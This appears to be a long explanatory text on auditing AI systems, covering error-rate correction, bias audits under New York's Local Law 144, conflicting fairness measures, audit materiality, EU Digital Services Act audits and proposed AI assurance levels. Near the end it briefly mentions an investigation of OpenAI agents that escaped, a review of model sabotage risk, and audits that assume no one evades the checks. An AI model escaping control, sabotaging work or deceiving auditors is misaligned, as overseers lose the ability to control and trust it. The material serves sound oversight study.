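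true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.059 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.10

The human checks are also a sample, so the corrected figure needs a wider interval than one based on the grader's 1,000 verdicts alone. The two rates may also differ between kinds of text. A grader that does well on office workers' résumés might miss mistakes about nursing qualifications, particularly if it and the model it grades were trained on similar data.

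The auditor also has to run the same input more than once, because a model that usually gets it right may sometimes get it wrong. A model that answered a question correctly 99 per cent of the time would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions that models get right every time. The best model scored 92.4 per cent.

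The Canadian province of Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it approved 20 companies to sell doctors "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The province's auditor general reviewed the selection in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The accuracy of the notes counted for 4 per cent of a bidder's score, and a presence in Ontario for as much as 30 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, adds that the process relied heavily on the companies' own claims and did not require live demonstrations.

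*Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that health officials tested all 20 AI scribes on two simulated consultations, and every scribe made at least one mistake. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Two consultations can show that a scribe makes mistakes, but they are far too few to measure how often. Even a scribe that handled both perfectly could fail up to 78 per cent of the time, by the formula for clean samples.

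In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objects that the tests used 2024 products and that newer ones are better. He may well be right about the newer products, but someone would have to test them to find out. Falk also says that every serious user expects a doctor to review the notes. If so, an auditor should also count the mistakes that remain after that review, since those end up in the patient's record.

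## How an AI system is tested for bias

A screening model can be right about 90 per cent of applicants and still let men through more often than women. An auditor checks for this by comparing outcomes between groups. New York City has a set procedure for its yearly bias audits of hiring tools. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least test for disparate impact. A rule has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but works out worse for one group, as a minimum height requirement would for women.

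### The New York method

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. An independent auditor can be any person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement who has not helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, does not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and has no direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. Pennard may arrange the audit itself, but each employer is responsible for ensuring that a valid audit exists before it uses the model.

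The auditor works from historical data, meaning records of real people the tool has assessed. The records can come from several employers. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but must explain why and say where the data came from. The city has not defined "statistically significant".

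The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic men with Black women. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which American employers reported the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. They do not include age or disability, so a model that gave lower scores to everyone over fifty could still show no disparity in the audit.

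If the tool decides who goes forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above that median. Then:

impact ratio = the group's rate / the rate of the group with the highest rate

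Using the median can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 80 of them are men, then 8 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. An auditor who knows where employers set their cut-offs should also calculate the ratio at those cut-offs.

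The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's rate and impact ratio. It also gives the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify this and still report the group's size and rate.

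The 2 per cent exception exists because ratios for small groups are unstable. In the city's own worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The example also contains an error that an auditor ought to catch. One table shows that the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants. Another, which splits them into men and women, adds up to 172 selected out of 395. The tables can't both be right, because 13 extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections. If the second table is right, the ratio for Hispanic applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84.

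Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law requires no specific action whatever the results. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, but it would still have to comply with the ordinary laws against discrimination.

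### Whether the gap could be chance

Suppose Pennard's model selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. A long-standing guideline in American employment law treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact.

The auditor also needs to know whether luck could explain the gap. If men and women really had the same chance, the best estimate of it would be the overall rate of 25 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would then be:

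√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0194

The actual difference is 0.10, or about 5.2 standard errors (z = 5.2). Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a million samples.

Now suppose the model selects 15 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The impact ratio is still 0.67, but the standard error is 0.087 and z is only about 1.2. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, so the auditor can't tell whether the model treats men and women differently. At these selection rates, the auditor would need about 145 men and 145 women to reach the usual threshold of z = 1.96.

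Very large samples have the opposite problem. If the model selected 30 per cent of 50,000 men and 29 per cent of 50,000 women, z would be about 3.5. The difference would almost certainly be real, but few people would call a ratio of 0.97 serious. An auditor should therefore report both z and the ratio. New York requires only the ratio, though anyone can calculate z from the numbers employers must publish.

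The ratio also depends on the overall pass rate. If the model passed 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women, the ratio would be 0.83, above four-fifths, even though the model would be rejecting women two and a half times as often as men.

### The dispute over the four-fifths guideline

The four-fifths figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.8 was never proof that an employer had broken the law. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines set out how to prove this, mainly through studies showing that a test predicts job performance.

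In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful. Its Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits over such gaps will be tempted to select people by race to even out the numbers, which is itself discrimination. The office also objects to the burden of proof, since one type of validation study had 34 "essential" items to document. It would still allow statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

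On 8 December, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, voted two to one to stop collecting the EEO-1 report and also rescinded its hiring guidelines, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said discrimination would become harder to prove. She cited a recent case against a waste company in which the reports had shown only one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years.

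Title VII itself has not changed, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact. Some states are also tightening their rules. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that, since January, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A new Connecticut law does not require bias audits, but it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues. Pennard therefore still has good reason to calculate its impact ratios. New York City's formula does not depend on the federal guidelines because it is in the city's own rule, but that rule takes its groups from the EEO-1 form, so the city may have to write its own list.

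### What auditors in New York found

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under Local Law 144 and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Interviewees described three problems with the audits: missing demographic data, data pooled from other employers, and uncertainty about what the law covered.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. The city does not let auditors guess the missing answers from names or infer them with software. This prevents errors from wrong guesses, but the results can still be wrong because applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. If the model selected 30 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women who stated their sex, the ratio of the two rates would be 1, even if the model had rejected nearly every woman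 who left the question blank.

Auditors elsewhere have tried to work without demographic data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an unsupervised tool that looks for clusters of similar people whom an algorithm treats unusually. The auditor can then check who is in those clusters. If Pennard's model gave low scores to a cluster of people with career breaks and part-time jobs, for instance, the auditor would want to find out how many were women. But people in a cluster can also score low for a good reason, such as lacking a licence the job requires.

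Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can conceal bias because the employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job. Suppose Pennard combines the records of a hospital hiring nurses with those of a haulage firm hiring drivers:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 320 of 800 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Drivers | 20 of 200 (10%) | 220 of 800 (27.5%) | 0.36 |
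| Both | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 1.00 |

Women do much worse than men in both jobs, yet the pooled figures show no difference, because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Both employers could publish the pooled ratio, but an auditor can avoid the problem by calculating the ratios for each job separately, if there are enough applicants.

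The uncertainty about scope comes from the city's definition of an automated tool. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gave Pennard's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight could argue that it did not need an audit, even if the recruiter nearly always agreed with the score. Groves and colleagues found that most companies had avoided acting under the law, partly because the definition had become so narrow. They counted only nineteen published audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). State investigators later examined 32 companies with published audits and found 17 potential violations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,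 NYC Promises Improvements*.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Practising auditors have therefore written their own criteria. Those in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) draw on the law and on the auditors' experience of testing for bias and assessing ethical risk, because the auditors consider a purely mathematical test insufficient. Their approach is probably more informative than a table of ratios, but an employer could find another auditor who would supply only the table.

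### Measures of fairness that conflict

An impact ratio does not account for whether applicants are qualified. A submission in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based solely on these ratios equates bias with any difference between groups. If 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women who applied for a job had the required licence, a model that selected exactly those people would have an impact ratio of 0.6 for women.

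An auditor can instead compare the model's errors. But in 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that error rates and precision are tied together in a way that makes it impossible, in most real cases, to equalise all of them. For any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms mean the following, with hiring as the example:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who are actually qualified.
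- PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for precision: the share of the people selected who are qualified.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified people whom the model rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people whom the model selects.

Suppose Pennard's model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 for both men and women. An employer could trust its positive predictions equally for both, and a qualified woman would be as likely to be selected as a qualified man. But suppose half of the men and only 30 per cent of the women are qualified.

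Among 1,000 men, 500 are qualified, and the model selects 70 per cent of them, or 350. Those 350 must make up 60 per cent of all the men it selects, so it must also select about 233 of the 500 unqualified men, a false positive rate of 0.47. Among 1,000 women, 300 are qualified, and the model selects 70 per cent of them, or 210. To meet the same 60 per cent requirement, it must also select 140 of the 700 unqualified women, a false positive rate of 0.20. An unqualified man is therefore more than twice as likely as an unqualified woman to get an interview.

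The false positive rates can differ without anyone intending it, because the base rates differ. Pennard could equalise the false positive rates only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ. All three measures can be equal if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. The model in this example also selects 583 men and 350 women, an impact ratio of 0.60, so it would pass a test of equal precision and equal sensitivity but fall well below the four-fifths guideline.

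### COMPAS

The best-known argument over these measures concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In a 2016 investigation, ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the two years after they were scored. Among those with no new offence on record, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score, so the false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants.

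Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated a similar risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among people with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The company based its defence on this measure, which Chouldechova calls positive predictive value (PPV).

Both sets of figures were correct, and both measures are defensible. A judge wants a high score to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled dangerous, which was much higher for Black defendants. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, COMPAS could not have equalised the positive predictive value (PPV) and both error rates unless its predictions were perfect.

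The base rates are also open to dispute, because police records only show who was caught. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing. The formula still works, but it describes errors in predicting arrests rather than crimes. Hiring has a similar problem when "qualified" means that a manager gave someone a good review.

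Accountants also have to choose between defensible measures, but the auditor rarely makes the choice. Airlines, for example, used to leave most of the future payments on long aircraft leases out of the debts on their balance sheets. Some people thought this reasonable, since the airline did not own the aircraft, while others thought it hid a real obligation. The International Accounting Standards Board settled the matter with a rule that took effect in 2019. Most such leases now count as debts, and auditors have to apply the rule even if they disagree with it.

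Nobody has settled the equivalent question for AI systems. New York chose the impact ratio for hiring but set no pass mark and did not say what to do about differences in error rates. Pennard could therefore calculate five measures and publish the one that made it look best. To prevent this, the auditor should agree on the main measure with Pennard before anyone sees the results, explain the choice in the report, and include the other figures. The report would then show employers what Pennard had sacrificed on the other measures, though not which measure is right.

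### Testing language models by changing names

Researchers have tested language models for bias with the method that Bertrand and Mullainathan used on employers. They give a model the same résumé under different names and compare the scores. The method suits models because a model can score one résumé under hundreds of names without the earlier ones affecting the later scores. Any average difference in scores must come from the names, as long as the researchers run each version often enough to allow for random variation.

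In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men scored lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A difference of this size would have little effect on an impact ratio. If a model selected 30 per cent of white men and 28 per cent of equally qualified Black men, the ratio would be 0.93, but 200 of every 10,000 Black men would miss out on an interview because of the gap.

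The result of a bias test can depend on how the task is worded. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks began with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added details a real employer would include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

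Karvonen and Marks also found patterns in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This usually reduced the differences to less than 1 per cent, and always to less than 2.5 per cent. The method requires white-box access, so Pennard could not use it without its supplier's cooperation.

The two studies found bias in opposite directions for Black men, so an auditor has good reason not to assume a direction in advance. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the results are weak evidence about the model Pennard rents now. An auditor would have to repeat the test on that version, with the prompts and cut-offs that employers use.

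Changing names also can't detect every kind of bias. If Pennard's model marks down anyone who has taken two years off work, it will do so whether the name at the top is Emily or Greg. More women than men take such breaks, so women will do worse overall and the impact ratio will show it. An auditor should run both tests. If the impact ratio is 0.67 but changing the names makes no difference, the auditor should then find out which other details lower women's scores and whether they matter for the job. The auditor should check the use of addresses especially carefully, because they can reveal race, and Illinois now bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for it.

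Recruiters may not correct a biased model, though employers often say that a recruiter makes the final decision. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time. Real recruiters might be more careful, because the participants would not have to work with the people they chose. An auditor can check whether recruiters correct a model's bias by calculating the impact ratio twice, first for the model's recommendations and then for the people the recruiters interviewed.

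Agents also make other kinds of decisions. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that the prominent audits look at high-stakes settings such as hiring and child protection. It instead samples everyday activities to find where agents treat people differently, then examines which of those cases people think matter most. Pennard's agent might shortlist men and women at the same rate but offer women less convenient interview times or write to them less warmly. To detect this, the auditor would also have to change the names in the scheduling and writing tasks.

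## What the auditor may conclude: materiality, levels of assurance and the report

Suppose Pennard's three auditors have finished testing. The financial auditor found $15,000 of income recorded in the wrong year. The IT auditor found two software changes that no second engineer had approved. The AI auditor found an impact ratio of 0.78 for women applying for warehouse jobs. Most audits find faults, so before signing a report, each auditor has to decide whether the faults are serious enough to change the conclusion, and how much risk of having missed a worse one to accept.

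### Materiality in money

In a financial audit, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors usually set the threshold as a sum of money before they start testing, and a common rule of thumb is 5 per cent of profit before tax. If the supermarket chain that uses Pennard's screener made a profit of $40 million, its auditor might set materiality at $2 million. Errors totalling less than that would not by themselves change the opinion.

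The auditor adds errors together, so overstatements of $1.2 million and $900,000 would cross the threshold even though neither would alone. A much smaller error can also be material because of what it conceals. An error of $50,000 could matter if it hid a bribe or a breach of the terms of the supermarket's bank loan.

### The audit risk model

Auditors also decide in advance how much risk of a wrong opinion they will accept, and then work out how much testing that requires. The traditional formula is:

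AR = IR × CR × DR

- AR, audit risk, is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong.
- IR, inherent risk, is the chance that a material error arises in the first place, before any controls operate.
- CR, control risk, is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct such an error.
- DR, detection risk, is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it too.

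The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but can change only detection risk (DR). Suppose the supermarket's auditor wants an audit risk of 5 per cent, cautiously puts inherent risk at 100 per cent, and thinks the controls would catch half of all material errors, which makes control risk 50 per cent. Then 0.05 = 1.00 × 0.50 × DR, so detection risk can be at most 0.10. The tests must have at least a 90 per cent chance of finding a material error that got past the controls.

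If the controls turned out to be useless, control risk would be 100 per cent and the detection risk would have to fall to 5 per cent. The auditor would then have to test more invoices. If a material error would affect at least 5 per cent of invoices, the formula for clean samples gives 45 invoices without an error for a detection risk of 10 per cent, and 59 for 5 per cent.

Many auditors rate the risks as high, medium or low because nobody can measure them precisely. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits of very large online platforms, requires auditors to analyse the same three risks but does not require numerical ratings.

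### Why these tools don't transfer directly to AI

The supermarket's auditor can add up the errors from an overvalued warehouse and an unrecorded bill because both are measured in money. AI harms have no common unit, so if Pennard's screener unfairly denied 200 women interviews and revealed one man's medical history to a stranger, an auditor could not add the two harms together.

Financial materiality also depends on what matters to the people who read the report, and the people an AI system harms are often not among them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. Their filings covered two-thirds of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to social systems. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving safety failures or limitations, the filings named only the company itself as harmed. Although these were filings rather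 than audit reports, both follow the same test of what matters to investors. If Pennard's low impact ratio never led to a lawsuit or a lost customer, its investors might reasonably ignore it, but the rejected women would still have reason to care about it.

Some AI failures may also be rare and very large. Pennard's agent might complete a million tasks correctly and then reject every applicant in an employer's records. A sample of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly miss this, and the average error rate would look very low. A 5 per cent risk of a wrong opinion may be tolerable when the error is a few million dollars in a set of accounts, but it is hardly tolerable when a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

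Another weakness of the risk model is that it needs reasonable estimates of inherent and control risk, and auditors have much less experience with new AI models than with supermarkets. People also tend to estimate the two risks separately, although the same cause can raise both. Suppose Pennard has a second copy of its language model check the first one's work. The auditor sets control risk at 50 per cent, based on ordinary mistakes, but the second copy has the same blind spots as the first and misses 90 per cent of serious mistakes. With inherent risk at 100 per cent and detection risk at 10 per cent, the audit risk would be 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.10, or 9 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent the auditor estimated.

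### Possible substitutes

An auditor could set a separate threshold for each type of harm. For Pennard, the auditor might treat as material any impact ratio below 0.8, any accuracy figure more than three points below the advertised one, and any leak of an applicant's data. This avoids adding different kinds of harm together, but someone has to justify each threshold, and Pennard would have an interest in lenient ones. A system could also narrowly pass every test and still be worse overall than one that narrowly failed a single test.

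Another approach is to treat any breach of a legal requirement as material in itself. Pennard then couldn't argue that a breach cost too little to matter. But an email sent a day late might count for as much as a biased model, unless the law or the auditor ranked the requirements.

The European rules largely leave the choice of materiality threshold to the auditor, who may express it in words or numbers. The European Commission defines the threshold as the point beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect the audit's findings, conclusions and opinions. This is close to circular, while the accountants' definition at least refers to the decisions of people who rely on the report.

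Auditors also need to know how much an AI system can change before they have to examine it again. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this, including on how large a gain in a model's capabilities should require a new certification.

### Opinions on accounts

If the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects, the financial auditor gives an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. Otherwise the opinion depends on the kind of problem and how far it spreads:

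| | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose Pennard recorded all its three-year subscriptions as income on the day customers signed. If subscriptions were a small part of its business, the auditor might give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts were fair except for that income. If they were nearly all of its business, the auditor would probably give an adverse opinion. If Pennard had lost its contracts and ledgers in a fire, the auditor might have to disclaim an opinion.

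Companies usually avoid these outcomes by correcting the errors their auditors find. Listed companies have little choice, because American regulators generally don't accept their accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion. A company can therefore receive a clean opinion even if its auditor found errors. A clean report can also include a warning that the company may not survive the next year, so it doesn't mean that the company is healthy.

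### SOC 2 reports

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

Pennard could get a clean Type 1 report dated 30 June if it had a sound rule for approving software changes on that day, even if its engineers ignored the rule from 1 July. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would have to sample changes from the whole period. The report would list each control, the test and the result, so an employer could read that 2 of 25 sampled changes lacked a second approval. The opinion might still be unqualified if other controls made up for the lapse, but an employer that cared a great deal about software changes could disagree and ask Pennard for an explanation. Readers of a one-page financial opinion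 seldom have enough detail to do that.

A Type 2 report still has gaps. Pennard may leave its suppliers' controls out of scope, as long as the report makes this clear, and the supplier of its language model would be an obvious one to exclude. The report also doesn't cover anything after the period ends. If an employer signs up four months later, Pennard might offer a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but that assurance comes from Pennard, not the auditor.

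An AI auditor could make the same distinction by stating whether a conclusion covers one version of the screener on one date or its scores over a whole year.

### What auditors may conclude under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors must reach a reasonable level of assurance, which the regulation's preamble describes as high but not absolute confidence that no misstatement went undetected (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

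The auditor gives one of three conclusions on each legal obligation:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks it used or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

The auditor then combines these conclusions into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance either way must explain why.

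### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it is partly describing its own work. Its figures give the following results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
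| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives a higher count for the first round, with negative reports for 18 of the 19 platforms. This is probably because it includes the two platforms that received no overall opinion but had negative conclusions on some obligations. In 2025 the only fully positive opinion went to Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports by December.

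In 2025 only 6 per cent of conclusions were negative, yet 83 per cent of overall opinions were, mainly because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform has 80 obligations and an independent 2 per cent chance of failing each one, it has an 80 per cent chance of failing at least one. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion, because a platform that sent some notices late gets the same result as one that ignored a serious danger to children. Platforms most often failed the requirement to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of audit reports were negative on this requirement.

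Auditors also seem to have applied the rule for overall opinions inconsistently. Under the regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if the conclusion on at least one obligation is negative. KPMG found that X, formerly Twitter, had no negative conclusions in 2025 but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. That result is hard to explain. For Facebook and Instagram, open investigations led the auditor to give no overall opinion.

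Comparisons between years also need care. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative conclusions in 2024, but had the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, which may have exaggerated the change.

### What the auditors left out

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines most of the first-round reports and finds that the auditors often avoided the hardest questions. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating the company and might have contrary evidence. EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel argues that nothing in the Act allows an auditor to skip an obligation for this reason, and that an investigation ought to make an audit more useful.

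Albert (2025) explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that auditors are cautious because they fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. As a result, auditors in the first round gave four platforms no conclusion on their main duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as dangers to public health or elections.

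FTI Consulting, which isn't part of the group, audited X in the first round and gave negative conclusions on some of these duties even though the Commission was investigating them. According to the report published by X (2024), FTI left out obligations for which it had too little evidence to give any level of assurance. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the second round. BDO (2025) states that it planned its work to obtain reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, but it withheld conclusions on obligations under investigation. Readers therefore learned less from the second audit about how X handled the risks that most worried the Commission.

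Even a positive conclusion could mean less than it appeared to. Holznagel reports that EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, and often used Facebook's own definitions. For example, the Act requires decisions on certain user complaints to be "timely", which Facebook took to mean within 72 hours. In its report on YouTube, EY also declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, even though recommendation algorithms were a large part of the reason for having these audits. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn included similar statements.

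The regulation is partly to blame, since it only requires auditors to test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. But Holznagel argues that research and press reports about these algorithms should have raised such doubts.

The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the documents do not address whether companies keep their users safe. The documents do show that an auditor can reject a client's reasoning. Pornhub refused to check the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. FTI disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

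These audits will soon cover the AI assistant ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, as Rijo reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT's additional duties apply from the end of December, and under the regulation's timetable the auditor should finish the first report by about the end of 2027. A report that gave no assurance on algorithms would not cover most of what people use ChatGPT for.

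### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

The accountants' two grades, limited and reasonable assurance, do not show readers how much of an AI company the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. In January 2026 they described the levels as follows:

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor still has to assume | When the methods might be ready |
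|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access; safety records, training logs and staff interviews | The parts sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
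| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware and sites at short notice | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

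They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These developers might be, for example, companies that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

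AAL-1 was the highest level that audits had reached in practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and assessments covered models far more often than how companies were run. Brundage and colleagues count the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

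The investigators who later examined OpenAI's escaped agents had less time and access to the model than AAL-1 normally requires. They were investigating an incident rather than auditing the company, but a reader who saw only the words "independent investigation" might not have noticed the difference.

### Testing the levels

The most useful part of the scheme is probably the list of remaining assumptions. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. From the list, the reader would know that the auditor had largely taken the company's word about everything else, including whether it had a more dangerous model internally. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model was the one customers used. These checks could expose carelessness or selective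 reporting, but not a well-organised fraud.

The levels give a less clear idea of how likely an audit is to find a fault. Brundage and colleagues define them mainly by the auditor's access, time and methods, and the AuditBench experiments showed that auditors with more access do not always find more faults. The AI agent's best success rate in those experiments was 58 per cent, which corresponds to a detection risk of 42 per cent. At that detection risk, inherent risk multiplied by control risk would have to be below 12 per cent to get an overall audit risk of 5 per cent. A stronger team would probably do better than that agent, but planting faults and counting how many the auditors find still seems the most direct way to measure how likely an audit at a given level is to find them.

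An audit's access and duration can also correspond to different levels. An auditor with white-box access for two weeks would have AAL-3 access but less time than an AAL-1 audit usually takes. The report should state the access, time and scope separately, because the level alone would not show this mismatch.

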